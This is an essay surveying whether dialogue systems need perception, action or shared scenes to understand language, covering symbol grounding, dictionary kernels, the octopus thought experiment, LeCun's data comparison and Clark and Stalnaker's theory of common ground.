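# Grounded language and common ground: whether dialogue systems need multimodal environments to understand as people do

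## The question and the two meanings of grounding

People learn to talk while they look at things, handle them and deal with other people, whereas a language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, learns mostly from written text. Researchers have long disagreed about whether a machine could understand language as people do without senses, a body or anyone to talk to. The disagreement matters to people who build dialogue systems, which are programs that hold conversations, because they have to decide whether to train them on pictures and sound, in simulated houses and alongside people, or just on more text.

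Two people are putting away crockery. One holds out a mug and says, "Put it next to the other one." The second looks at the shelf, asks "The blue one?", gets a nod and sets the mug down. To do this, the listener has to know what putting is, what "next to" means on a shelf and which colour is blue. Perceptual grounding is the connection, through the senses or action, between a word and the things it stands for.

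A listener could have all of these skills with mugs and colours and still not know which thing is "it" and which is "the other one". Those words work because both people can see the mug in the speaker's hand, both know that another mug is already on the shelf, and each can count on the other knowing this. Partners' common ground is what they take for granted together in this way. The question about the blue one and the nod that answered it added to their common ground. Conversational grounding means adding to common ground and checking it until the partners have understood each other well enough for what they are doing.

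Either kind of grounding can happen without the other. A child alone with a picture book may connect the word "blue" with blue things. Two people who agree on a date by text message build common ground without a shared scene to look at.

Researchers in language technology have tended to use one word for both meanings. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, reviewed papers from 1980 to 2020 that mention grounding in the title or abstract. They report that researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, call almost any linking of text to data or images "grounding", while cognitive scientists mean the process by which two speakers establish what they must share for communication to succeed. The difference affects how a system handles a request. In what Chandu and colleagues call static grounding, a person asks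 about the weather, and the system finds the matching entry in a database and turns it into a sentence. Everyone assumes that the database is right and that the question was clear. In dynamic grounding, the system can ask the person to clarify, and they go back and forth until they agree on what the person wants. The system looks up the answer only after they agree. Most of the research assumed static grounding.

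*Building Common Ground in Dialogue*, a survey by Anikina, Leippert and Ostermann that started from 448 papers, makes the same distinction between "symbol grounding" and "communicative grounding", and also finds that language technologists are mostly concerned with the first. Chandu and colleagues go further and argue that the cognitive scientists' meaning includes the technologists' one. That seems hasty, given the child with the picture book. It is safer to ask about each meaning separately.

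### How the models differ

A language model begins as a large set of adjustable numbers. Its developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then uses the tokens so far to estimate the probability of every possible next token. The training program compares this estimate with the actual next token and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more probable in that context. It repeats this over hundreds of billions of words. Tokens that appear in similar contexts, such as "mug" and "cup", end up with similar vectors, even though the training involves no actual mugs or cups. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, connect this to the distributional hypothesis, an old idea in linguistics that one can infer a word's meaning from the contexts it appears in.

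A text-only model learns only from written text, while a multimodal model also learns from images, sound, video or records of action. One common method is to train the model to tell matching pairs of images and captions from mismatched ones, so that photographs of mugs and the word "mug" acquire nearby vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that this is still learning from what tends to occur together, but across two kinds of data. Some find this deflating because it suggests that pictures are just more data, while others find it encouraging because it suggests that text was already the right sort of data.

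An interactive environment is a real or simulated setting in which a learner acts, perceives what happens and may talk with others. The learner's actions affect what it encounters next, so the data are not fixed in advance. Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) illustrate the difference in *Experience Grounds Language* by asking whether a ceramic or a paper plate would make the better frisbee. They predicted that a learner that had only watched videos would probably fail because it had never thrown anything.

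Many current systems are hard to place in this scheme because they can act in an environment without having learned language in one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", code that calls the model repeatedly, passes its output to tools and returns the results. An agent that deletes a file and then cannot open it has received some feedback from the world about the word "delete". But that feedback arrives mostly as text, and it changes the model only if developers later train the model on the record.

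The leading models of 2026 are multimodal from the start. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* calls that family of models "natively multimodal" and lists text, images, audio and video as inputs, with text as the only output. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) describes a cheaper related model the same way. The largest developers are therefore no longer deciding whether to add pictures. It is harder to tell what the pictures contribute to the models' grasp of language, because these models have no text-only versions to compare them with.

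### Four claims in one question

Whether dialogue systems "need multimodal environments" runs together at least four claims, and each can be true while others are false.

  1. The necessity claim: understanding language requires senses.

  2. The training claim: training on perception makes a model better at language.

  3. The participation claim: training must include action and partners.

  4. The shared-scene claim: a system must perceive the same scene as its partner while they talk.

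The necessity claim applies to every possible being that understands. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) considers a closely related claim, that nothing can think unless it can sense or once could. A single possible counterexample would refute such a claim, and no set of test scores would establish it. The training claim is a matter of degree that experiments can measure. If pictures only help a model learn faster what text would have taught it anyway, the training claim holds but the necessity claim gets no support. Conversely, pictures might give a model's word "red" a meaning it lacked before without changing the model's score on any written exam.

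Bisk and colleagues give the best-known account of how action and partners go beyond perception. They rank the material a learner has access to in five "world scopes": a small collection of texts, the internet, perception, embodiment and social life. Their slogans are that you can't learn language from the radio, from a television, or by yourself, and each comes with a test. A learner has not got past the radio if it can succeed at its task without perception. It has not got past the television if someone could list all its possible actions and their consequences, and it is still learning by itself if it can reach its goals without cooperating with a person. The ranking assumes that each scope contains the one before, but action and partners can occur separately. A robot alone in a warehouse acts without partners, and a program that learned entirely by correspondence would have partners without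 a body. The claim that understanding requires participation may therefore turn out to be right about only one of the two.

Unlike the other claims, the shared-scene claim is about what a system has access to during the conversation. A friend on the telephone has seen and touched things all their life but still cannot tell which mug is "the other one". A text-only model might do better if it had an accurate written list of what is on the shelf and what each person is holding. In an example from Chalmers, a sighted speaker says "That person is hungry", and a hearer with no senses beyond language replies "OK, that person is hungry", referring to the right person through the speaker's pointing. The hearer could go on to discuss the person's lunch but could not find them in the room. The shared-scene claim looks plausible for conversations about crockery and plainly false for conversations about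 tax law, so it has to be judged task by task.

### Three yardsticks for understanding

The phrase "as people do" is no clearer than "need". One test is whether a system gives correct answers and draws correct inferences. For example, a reader of "I parked my car in the compact parking space because it looked small enough" should know that "it" refers to the car, and that "it" would refer to the space if "small" were changed to "big". In 2020, Bisk and colleagues used this pair of sentences as an example of what was still difficult for systems that learn only from text.

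*What does it mean to understand language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes shallow understanding, which captures how words fit together and how people use them, from deep understanding, which builds a mental model of the situation. For example, a person who reads that a man transfers wet glue from one piece of wood to another may picture him scraping it across with a knife or pressing the two pieces together. Shallow understanding may be enough for exchanging pleasantries with a receptionist, so a right answer to an easy question will not show which kind of understanding produced it.

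How close models come to people also depends on the format of the test. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models abstract words and asked for whatever properties came to mind. They sorted the replies into categories such as sensorimotor, emotional and social, then checked whether models and people drew on the same categories for the same words. No model's correlation with people rose above about 0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement, while groups of people correlated with one another at above 0.9. But when the researchers named the dimensions and asked for ratings of words on each, the best models came within about 0.1 of the human level.

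A second measure is how well a system works with a partner, such as whether the mug ends up in the right place and how much talk that takes. The results can differ from those of a language test. Two people with no common language can get a sofa up a staircase, though they would do badly on each other's reading tests. A system could answer every exam question about "next to" and still put the mug beside the wrong object because it never asked which one was meant.

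The third is whether a system's words really refer to anything, or are about mugs only for the people who read them. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this connection between words and things referential grounding. They distinguish it from four other things called grounding, including sensorimotor and communicative grounding, and argue that it requires neither images nor a body, and that images do not guarantee it. They add that having this connection doesn't mean a model understands anything. A toddler who points at the neighbour's cat and says "cat" meets the standard for reference but would fail almost any written test.

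Some people require more than these three yardsticks for understanding. In the debate slides *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, Chalmers (2023) separates behaving as if one understands from experiencing as if one understands. The second involves consciousness, which none of the yardsticks requires. In adults the three yardsticks mostly go together, and ordinary speech uses the one word "understand" for all of them. There is no reason to expect them to go together in machines.

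### A divided field

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 327 language researchers from May and June 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, could understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 67% agreed that a multimodal model could. The respondents were about 5% of those who qualified by having at least two recent publications in the field.

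Respondents were asked only whether some possible model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense, so the 49% who disagreed were rejecting a weak claim. Michael and colleagues left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should, so people may have used different definitions. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could in principle measure understanding, well below the share who thought that text alone could produce it. Americans made up 58% of the sample but only 35% of the members of the field's main professional association. Since 61% of respondents in the United States agreed with the text-only statement, against 31% in Europe, the even split probably somewhat overstates support for the text-only view.

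We also can't tell from the 16-point gap what changed people's minds, because the multimodal statement's examples, "images, sensor and actuator data", covered both seeing and acting.

The NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness held a public debate on the same disagreement, *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, in New York on 24 March 2023. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, the psychologist Brenden Lake and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued yes. Chalmers, the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and the psychologist Gary Lupyan argued no. In writings that Chalmers quotes, Lake and a co-author held that word meaning in both people and machines must rest on perception and action, and Browning and LeCun called the common sense of language models "skin deep".

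The two sides were closer than the ballot suggests. In his slides, Chalmers answered "no" for understanding in general and for good enough performance on cognitive tasks, but "yes" for some kinds of understanding, such as fully grasping redness or how to ride a bike. Asked whether current models understand, he answered "mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. Much of the dispute is over how much of language is like "red" in needing sensory grounding to be fully understood.

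The survey statements and the title of the debate were both about perceptual grounding. Neither mentioned partners or common ground, and they leave open most of what happened over the mug. In their 2026 textbook, van Duijn and colleagues still describe the field as "deeply divided" over whether models understand what they read and write. They add that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested whether acting in the world changes how a model represents the meanings of words.

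## The case that words must be tied to perception and action

The view that the "yes" side defended in New York goes back to *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), in which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Looking up one string of characters leads only to more characters, never to what they stand for. An adult who already speaks English might still manage it by guessing that the Chinese probably have words for water, mothers and the number two, as people have done to decipher dead scripts. So Harnad added a harder version, in which the learner has no first language and no experience to guess from. He thought that a computer that only manipulates symbols is in the same position as this second learner.

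Harnad's solution was to connect some symbols to the senses. A learner first retains traces of what things look, sound and feel like, which is enough to tell two things apart. The learner then finds out by trial and error which features matter for calling something a horse, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features. Once a few names are connected to the senses in this way, the learner can pick up others from descriptions that use them. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can pick out the first zebra they meet.

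Harnad's argument therefore requires only an initial set of words to be learned through the senses, since definitions can supply the rest. This is a weaker requirement than people often suppose. The next question is how large that initial set must be.

### Counting the words that definitions cannot supply

Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, with Harnad among them, answered this by treating a dictionary as a network. Each word is a point, and an arrow runs from every word in a definition to the word it defines. A dictionary of six words is small enough to do by hand, if one ignores grammatical filler such as "not", "what" and "with":

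- hot: not cold
- cold: not hot
- drink: what one does with a liquid
- liquid: what one can drink, hot or cold
- tea: a hot liquid
- mug: what one drinks tea from

We can delete "mug" because no definition uses it, and anyone who knows the other words can work out what it means. Once "mug" is gone, no remaining definition uses "tea", so we can delete that too. Each of the other four words helps to define another, so we stop there. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues call the remaining words the kernel.

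The kernel is still bigger than it needs to be. "Hot" and "cold" define each other, and so do "drink" and "liquid". A reader who knows neither word in one of these loops can't learn either by looking it up, so the reader must already know at least one word from each loop. Two words are enough here. Someone who knows "hot" and "drink" can learn "cold" from "hot", then "liquid", then "tea", then "mug". The three other pairs that take one word from each loop would work equally well. In a dictionary of any size, a set of words can define all the others exactly when it contains at least one word from every loop.

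Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard. An optimising program found it for two learner's dictionaries, but for two larger works it found only sets close to the smallest after several days of computing.

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest defining set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 (8.9%) | 373 (1.5%) |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 (7.5%) | 452 (1.5%) |
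| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 (11.5%) | 1,094 (1.3%) |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 (12.0%) | 1,396 (1.5%) |

So in principle, a person who had learned between about 370 and 1,400 well-chosen words by other means could learn the rest of the dictionary by reading its definitions. In practice they would need more, because the analysis used only the first meaning of each word and ignored word order, and a definition rarely teaches a word completely. The Cambridge and Longman editors had tried to define every word using a fixed list of 2,000 words, but the network of definitions showed that they had not kept to it.

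Most of the words at the bottom are unlike "mug" and "blue", which a parent can teach by pointing. The largest part of the kernel is a tightly connected core, whose definitions use no words from outside it. Core words are more common than other words and people learn them younger, but on average they are no more concrete than the words outside the kernel. Every smallest defining set draws at least half of its words from this core, and those words are less concrete than the core's average. The differences are modest, but they count against a simple account in which the senses supply the concrete words and definitions build the abstract ones from them. Apparently, people also have to learn some fairly abstract words some way other than through definitions.

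The network does prove that people can't learn every word by looking up definitions. It doesn't prove that the missing part is sensory, which Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues state as an assumption. Unlike a person with only a dictionary, a language model is trained on a vast number of sentences in which people fill mugs, drop them and leave them in the sink. Defenders of text-only learning and their opponents disagree about whether seeing words used this way lets a learner escape the loop of words defined by other words, or just makes the loop enormous.

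### Concepts made of perception

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou went further than Harnad in *Perceptual Symbol Systems* (1999). In Harnad's account, symbols are grounded in the senses, but the mind can then combine them without returning to perception. Barsalou denied that the mind has a separate layer of symbols. He thought its symbols are themselves traces left by perception.

When someone picks up a mug, some of their neurons respond to its shape and colour and others to its weight and warmth. Attention selects part of this activity, such as the response to the handle, and brain regions that link the senses store a record of it. Barsalou called this record a perceptual symbol. It is much sketchier than a photograph, and the person need not be aware of it. It can come from any of the senses, from movement, or from internal states, such as the feeling of straining at a lid or losing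 one's temper.

After a person has handled many mugs, the brain's records of handles, rims, heat and clinking combine into a common frame. This frame and the brain's ability to reactivate parts of it form a simulator, which can produce any number of simulations, such as a mug seen from above, a mug too hot to hold, or a mug in pieces on the floor. Having the concept of a mug means having this simulator. Thinking of a mug means running it, which partially reactivates the brain areas that were active when the person handled real ones. Words control the simulators. Hearing "mug" starts one, and a sentence combines several, which is how a listener can imagine a mug on a cloud without having seen one.

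Abstract words are the obvious difficulty, since truth, for example, doesn't look like anything. Barsalou's answer was that such words pick out parts of whole events, including parts that happen in one's own head. Suppose someone says there is a mug on the shelf. The listener simulates a mug on a shelf, looks at the real shelf, and finds that the two match. After enough such experiences with different things, the listener has a simulator for the experience of matching, which is called "true", while failing to match is called "false". This account is ingenious, and Barsalou offered it for one everyday sense of "true". It is harder to see how it would work for "mortgage", where the events include laws and banks that nobody perceives directly.

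If Harnad's theory is right, a text-only model lacks grounding for perhaps a few thousand words, and supplying it might ground the rest of the vocabulary without further work. If Barsalou's is right, that would not be enough, because each act of understanding draws on the senses again. Barsalou's theory is also more open to challenge from evidence about people, such as experiments on whether listeners simulate what they hear and the ordinary fluency of people blind from birth.

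### The World Scopes as forecasts

Neither theory predicts what a model trained on text will get wrong, but Bisk and colleagues did when they ranked learning material in five World Scopes. They expected gaps in text, however much of it there was, because people leave out what they assume everybody can see. For example, a writer reports that a mug broke but doesn't mention that it fell downwards. Researchers call this reporting bias. On this account, much physical knowledge is intuitive and perhaps impossible to put into words, yet readers need it to understand text.

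The best illustration of this case is the question "Is an orange more like a baseball or more like a banana?" It has no single right answer, and its value lies in what a learner could say about it.

| World Scope | What a learner could manage | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| A small collection of texts | Both are things one can hold | Nearly everything else |
| The internet | Oranges and baseballs both roll | How far each gives when squeezed, their surfaces and relative sizes; what "it" means in the parking-space sentence |
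| Perception | An orange is softer; whether this car will fit through that tunnel | How much force each can take; which plate makes the better frisbee |
| Embodiment | An orange handles like a baseball, but peels, squashes and feeds one like a banana | What words do to other people |
| Social life | Why someone has painted "BULL" on a fence | |

The last example comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin. A walker who reads the word infers that a dangerous animal is on the other side of the fence. Neither the danger nor the location is part of the word's meaning, and the walker works them out by asking why anyone would have put the word there.

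These forecasts, made in 2020, were about that year's models and the ones people expected next. On LAMBADA, a test in which a model supplies the last word of a passage, three models with between 1.5 and 17 billion parameters scored below 68%, within a few points of one another. GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored about 8 points higher but still got a quarter of the items wrong. Bisk and colleagues took this as a sign of diminishing returns. They also thought it unlikely that a neural network would ever reliably work out that there are people, events and causes unless its designers biased it towards such explanations.

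The pessimism about language looks wrong in hindsight. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, who argued the "yes" side in New York and is still one of the best-known critics of language models, now concedes that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams. Speaking on a panel in Seoul, he also pointed out that robots still struggle with household tasks that a ten-year-old can do untrained. This is roughly the gap one would expect from the upper World Scopes. But the leading models of 2026 are multimodal, so their exam results don't show whether training on text alone would have been enough.

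The test questions have also become less informative. Bisk and colleagues explained in plain English what makes an orange like a baseball and what makes it like a banana, and why throwing plates matters. Any model trained on the web since 2020 may have had that explanation in its training data, so a good answer from a current model reveals little about whether it could have answered without it. The same problem affects any published example meant to show the limits of text.

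### The octopus on the cable

In the same year, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the bolder claim, in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), that a system trained only on linguistic form could not learn meaning even in principle.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph over an undersea cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is superb at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies to A. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks what B thinks. O replies with a compliment, based on how B has responded to similar news. A is satisfied, but only because A assumes the reply came from a person who understood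 the plans. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and begs for advice on how to use them. O can't offer any useful advice because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

The definitions carry most of the weight here. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds in the air. Meaning is a relation between expressions and what speakers want to achieve by using them. In symbols,

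M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents, so that each item in M pairs an expression with an intent. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. Intents are about something outside language, such as getting the window open or finding out where B was born. Bender and Koller also recognise a conventional meaning, which stays the same from one occasion to the next and which a listener combines with the situation to work out the intent. Either way, one half of each pair never travels down the cable. They compare O to a system that has read all the Java programs on the internet, without ever seeing one run, and then has to say what a program will output.

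Critics have attacked the argument at several points, and the bear example is the weakest. O failed because the two people it overheard had never had to discuss bears. An octopus listening to every cable in the world would have read hunting manuals, news reports of attacks and arguments about whether to play dead. Today's chatbots can give A sensible advice. Someone who still thinks that they don't understand "bear" has to say that useful advice was never the test, in which case the argument rests on the definition alone and the story no longer supports it.

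A second reply is that a system could infer intents from text, even if we accept the definition. Scientists routinely infer things they can't observe from the patterns those things leave behind. People's intents are among the causes of what they write, so a system that predicts writing well enough might have to model them. Bender and Koller's argument holds only if this is impossible, but the absence of intents from the text shows only that the system would have to infer them.

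Merrill and colleagues made part of this precise in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021). Assertions in text carry clues about meaning. For example, when a programmer asserts in code that two expressions are equal, a reader learns something about their values without running the program. Merrill and colleagues asked whether a learner with enough such clues could work out which expressions mean the same. They proved that it can if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, but that the task can become impossible for any algorithm if an expression's value can change with its context. Human language is full of expressions that depend on context, such as "it" and "the other one", which made the request about the mug hard. The proof concerns artificial languages and the worst case, so it doesn't show that a model will fail on English. It does suggest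 that meaning is harder to learn from text alone for words that depend on the situation than for words like "zebra".

Others reject the definition because they think a word's meaning lies largely in its connections with other words. On their view, O has been learning meanings all along. Chalmers, among others, thinks that a being without senses could think, and on that view O's position is unusual but doesn't rule out understanding.

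One part of the octopus story still holds. If O were shown a coconut and a stick, it couldn't say which was the "coconut", because nothing in the messages linked the word to the look of the thing. (O might manage it from a good description if it had words for shapes that were already tied to what it sees, but those ties are the help Harnad said it needed.) This is a fair point about reference by sight, but it is much narrower than the claim that O understands nothing, and it no longer applies once O has a camera. Bender and Koller restricted their claim to systems trained on form alone and allowed that meaning might be learnable from data that also represent what speakers are talking about. Their argument therefore doesn't count against the multimodal models that most people now use, and whether those models have learned any meaning is a separate question.

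### LeCun's sum

LeCun makes a different argument, based on the quantity of data. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026), a DoNews report, gives the current version from an interview clip. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text publicly available on the internet, at about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerve carried about two megabytes a second to the brain. LeCun puts both totals at about 100 terabytes and concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

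The arithmetic is right, give or take the rounding:

- text: 20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes
- sight: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = about 115 terabytes

LeCun's figures have changed, though. In a 2024 interview, reproduced in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he assumed 10 trillion tokens at two bytes each and an optic nerve carrying 20 megabytes a second. That gave the child about 50 times as much data as the model, and he concluded that people take in far more through the senses than through language. By July 2026, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he was telling an audience in Paris that the two amounts are about the same. This is partly because the collections of text have grown, but more because he now puts the optic nerve at a tenth of his earlier figure. His conclusion has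 stayed the same, which suggests that it never depended much on the number.

The comparison corrects the common impression that children learn from very little. A four-year-old has heard only a small fraction of the language a model has read, but has had an enormous amount of other input, and anyone comparing how efficiently the two learn should count it. The comparison also makes it hard to maintain that the internet contains nearly everything.

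The byte count doesn't show how much of the visual input is useful. At two megabytes a second, an hour spent looking at a blank wall comes to 7.2 gigabytes, as much as 2.4 billion tokens of text, but nobody thinks the wall teaches as much as that text would. The podcast's host, Lex Fridman, objected that language is already highly compressed and so carries far more information per byte. LeCun replied that the environment is still much richer than anything language can express. That may well be true, but counting bytes can't support it, because it is a claim about what the bytes contain. Text can be compressed further too, so a fair comparison would need an estimate of how much of each remains after compression, and neither man offered one. Even that would not be enough, because a learner needs information relevant to the task. The exact pattern of a carpet is information, but it rarely matters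 in conversation. Children blind from birth get none of the 115 terabytes of visual input and still learn to talk.

LeCun would accept much of this, because his case rests more on the kind of data than on the amount. In the Paris talk, as The Next Web reports it, he described video as redundant but dense with information about how the world works, so that children learn about gravity and motion without anyone labelling what they see. He wants machines to have a world model, which predicts what will happen next from the present state of things and a possible action. He thinks predicting words can't produce one. A language model can assign a probability to every token in a finite list, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and models that try to predict the exact frame produce blurry images.

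His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The system makes one compact summary of a complete image or video and another of a version with pieces missing, then learns to predict the first summary from the second. Because it doesn't have to reproduce the pixels, it can ignore the carpet and track the bottle that is about to fall. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, LeCun and Randall Balestriero reported in October that a small model well supplied with data represents the world better than a language model 660 times its size.

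LeCun therefore disagrees with how most developers add images to their systems. In 2024 he called the visual extensions of language models "hacks", and in 2026 he was still arguing that a model that receives images as tokens mixed with text misses most of what happens in the physical world. He doesn't insist on a physical body, despite his talk of toddlers. He told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, but that the reality could be simulated, as in a rich enough video game.

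LeCun now makes a surprisingly mild claim about language. Nam (2026) reports in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* that, in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he contrasted systems that understand the real world, which are hard to achieve, with "systems that understand language, which turns out to be easy". He was speaking from a stage and may not have meant "understand" in any demanding sense, but the remark is far from the side he took in the New York debate. If we take it at face value, he concedes that machines learned language without understanding the real world, and claims that intelligence needs more than language. Someone building a dialogue system to explain tax law could accept both points and keep training it on text.

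The concession may be too generous, because understanding language depends partly on understanding the world. A reader who can't predict what happens when two pieces of wood are pressed together with wet glue between them will miss part of what a sentence about gluing them describes. If understanding a sentence deeply means having a mental model of the situation, then the worse a system models physical situations, the less deeply it understands sentences about them. How much it misses depends on how much of the physical world it can reconstruct from what people have written, which LeCun's calculation doesn't measure.

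## The case that meaning depends on what speakers share

A robot couldn't work out which mug is "the other one" from a world model alone, even an excellent one. Philosophers and psychologists who study conversation have built a theory of language around cases like this. Most accept that people connect words to the world through their senses, but think this explains only part of how people convey meaning to each other.

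### Four possible kitchens

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave the idea of common ground its modern form in *Assertion* (1978) and refined it in *Common Ground* (2002). He defines something as common ground in a group when everyone accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. Accepting something is weaker than believing it. An estate agent and a buyer may both think that "the second bedroom" is really a cupboard, but if each goes along with the phrase and expects the other to do the same, it is common ground that the home has a second bedroom.

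Stalnaker models common ground with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. The context set contains every world that fits what the partners accept so far, so it shrinks as they come to share more. If the two people putting away crockery have settled everything about the second mug except which of two places it is in and whether it is clean, four worlds remain.

| World | The second mug | At the start | After "It's on the shelf" | After "It's clean" |
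|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on the shelf, clean | open | open | open |
| 2 | on the shelf, dirty | open | open | ruled out |
| 3 | in the sink, clean | open | ruled out | ruled out |
| 4 | in the sink, dirty | open | ruled out | ruled out |

An assertion is a proposal to narrow the set. "It's on the shelf" is true in worlds 1 and 2, so if the listener goes along with it, the partners keep only the worlds that are in both sets:

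{1, 2, 3, 4} ∩ {1, 2} = {1, 2}

"It's clean" is true in worlds 1 and 3, and once the listener accepts it, only world 1 remains possible. If the listener had answered the first remark with "Are you sure?", all four worlds would have remained possible.

Sentences also take for granted things that nobody has stated. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, give the example "Even Connie has read *Ulysses*", which presupposes that other people have read it and that nobody expected Connie to. A listener who didn't know this will usually add it to the common ground without comment.

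Stalnaker's definition of common ground specifies what partners in a conversation must share, but not how they come to share it. It doesn't mention the senses, so a mug they are discussing could be in front of them both, described in a letter or part of a story they are making up.

### Three ways to share something

Clark and Marshall (1981), in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, show that the endless layers of belief can make a practical difference. Ann and Bob read in the early edition of the newspaper that the Roxy is showing *A Day at the Races* that night. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. Bob sees the correction and circles it in red. Ann later sees the correction and the circle, but Bob doesn't know that she has. She then asks him whether he has ever seen the film showing at the Roxy tonight. Both of them know which film it is, and Ann knows that Bob knows.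 Bob will still probably think she means *A Day at the Races*, because as far as he can tell she has read only the early edition.

One more layer of knowledge would prevent this misunderstanding, but Clark and Marshall can always invent a more complicated story in which that layer isn't enough either. So Ann seems to need to check infinitely many conditions before she can say "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight", yet she says it in a couple of seconds. In his 1996 chapter, also called *Common Ground*, Clark says that the best-known way of representing common ground is psychologically impossible.

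Clark and Marshall's solution is that people don't check the layers one by one. They look for a single piece of evidence that makes all of them reasonable to assume. If a mug is on the table between two people, and each can see the other looking at it, they can take the mug as shared, provided each assumes that the other is paying attention and can draw the obvious conclusion. There are three main sources of such evidence:

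- **Shared community.** Two Londoners can mention the Thames without explaining that it is a river, because each can assume that any Londoner knows.
- **Physical co-presence.** Both partners are perceiving the thing, and each can tell that the other is.
- **Linguistic co-presence.** One partner has just mentioned the thing. After "I bought a mug yesterday", both can call it "it".

Only physical co-presence requires both partners to perceive what they are talking about. Linguistic co-presence requires them to perceive the words, by ear, eye or fingertip. A text-only model therefore has some basis for linguistic co-presence, because its input contains the conversation so far, and for shared community, because it was trained on the writing of a great many communities. It has no information about the physical scene unless someone describes it. Shared community is a weaker basis than it looks,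 though, because each partner also needs a reason to think the other belongs to the community. A person typing to a chatbot has to guess what information it has, and the chatbot has little evidence about who is typing.

Looking at the same thing doesn't guarantee physical co-presence either. *Dissecting Common Ground* examines a misunderstood reference during an endoscopic operation at a teaching hospital, where part of the work is learning to recognise the relevant structures. Pointing at an artery doesn't much help someone who can't yet tell it from the surrounding tissue.

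### Getting a remark accepted

In Stalnaker's account, an assertion takes effect unless somebody rejects it. Clark and Schaefer think this leaves out most of what people do to make sure they understand each other. Suppose Ann says "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may hear "She's sleeping", or think she means Diane, or think that Connie is leaving her husband. He has no reason to object in any of these cases, so Ann narrows the context set in one way and Bob in another. Neither notices, and their later remarks build on the mistake.

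To prevent this, partners try to meet what Clark and Schaefer call the grounding criterion. Both must believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes, and each must believe that the other believes it. The speaker presents an utterance, and the listener accepts it by giving some evidence of having understood. These two phases together make a contribution, which Clark and Schaefer compare to a handshake because neither person can perform it alone.

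Clark and Schaefer analyse a recorded conversation in which one man asks another how much time off Norman gets. The second man says "pardon", hears the question again, says "oh" and answers "only Friday and Monday". The first man murmurs "m" and the talk moves on. On Clark and Schaefer's view, the first man succeeded in asking his question only once he had heard the answer and let it pass. If the reply had been "about six hundred pounds a month", he would have learned that the second man thought he was asking about pay. Moves that build or check common ground, such as "pardon", "oh" and "m", are called grounding acts.

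*Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding* (Clark and Krych, 2004) divides a listener's task into four levels: attending to the voice, identifying the words, understanding what the speaker means by them, and considering how to respond. Evidence of success at a higher level is also evidence of success at the lower ones. Someone who answers a question sensibly must have understood it, and so must have heard the words. A relevant reply is therefore excellent evidence of understanding between people, but it is risky evidence when it comes from a machine, which may produce a plausible reply to something it has misread. The octopus on the cable fooled A with such a reply when it praised the catapult.

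How much evidence of understanding partners need depends on what they are doing. A nod is enough for gossip, but a pilot reads an altitude back to the controller. This could start another endless series, because a nod is itself a signal that the speaker has to notice and accept. Clark and Schaefer answer that each step needs weaker evidence than the one before, so the speaker can accept a nod by doing little more than carrying on.

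The medium also affects how much effort it takes to give evidence of understanding. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) compares media by what they allow partners to do. Two people in a room can point, and can nod while the other is still talking. On the telephone they can't point, but they can still say "mm" at the right moment. Letter writers can do neither, but they can revise a sentence before sending it, and the reader can reread it. Partners tend to choose whatever takes the least combined effort. Checking "The blue one?" takes half a second across a kitchen and several days by post, so a letter writer does better to say which mug in the first place.

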